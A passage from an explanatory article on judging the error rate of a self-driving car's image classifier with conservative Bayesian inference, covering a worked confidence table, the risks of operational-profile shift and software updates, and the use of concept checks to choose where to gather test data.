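The name stands for probability of failure on demand. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that the car meets input x. An assessor starts with confidence based on how developers built and tested the network, then updates it with results from operation. Because nobody can justify a complete set of starting beliefs, Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the result for the least favourable starting beliefs that fit what the assessor knows.

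Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that pfd is at most ε = 1 in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is at most p = 1 in 1,000. After n correct answers without an error, the worst-case confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>].

| Correct answers in a row | Starting confidence 50% | Starting confidence 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
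| 1,000 | 71% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 98.9% | 99.9% |

A passed concept check might justify a higher starting confidence, although no accepted rule converts an influence score or a flip rate into a value of θ. After 5,000 correct answers, the starting value hardly matters. This is a strong argument for basing claims about error rates on performance, especially since a crash depends on what the car does, not on why its classifier chose a label.

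But the formula assumes that the network and its surroundings stay the same. If all 5,000 answers come from city streets, the formula can give the same 99% confidence in the billboard classifier, which may then fail on an unlit country road. Zhao and colleagues call a change in the operational profile a major challenge for every argument based on use in the field. A software update causes a similar problem, because the old results came from a different network. Developers can repeat a concept check on the new version before any customer drives with it, but evidence from the road takes time to collect again.

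The check can also reveal a fault before it causes a crash. After the failed audit, the developer of the road-condition classifier could photograph wet country roads without advertising after dark and measure accuracy there. A sufficiently varied accuracy test would have revealed the same fault, but the developer had no particular reason to include those roads before the audit.

For this reason, it seems best to support the claim about error rates with measured performance, and to use the concept check to help decide where to measure it. Where evidence is limited, Zhao and colleagues recommend restricting operation at first and relaxing the limits as confidence grows. A developer with only city data could therefore keep the car off unlit country roads until it has separate results from those roads.
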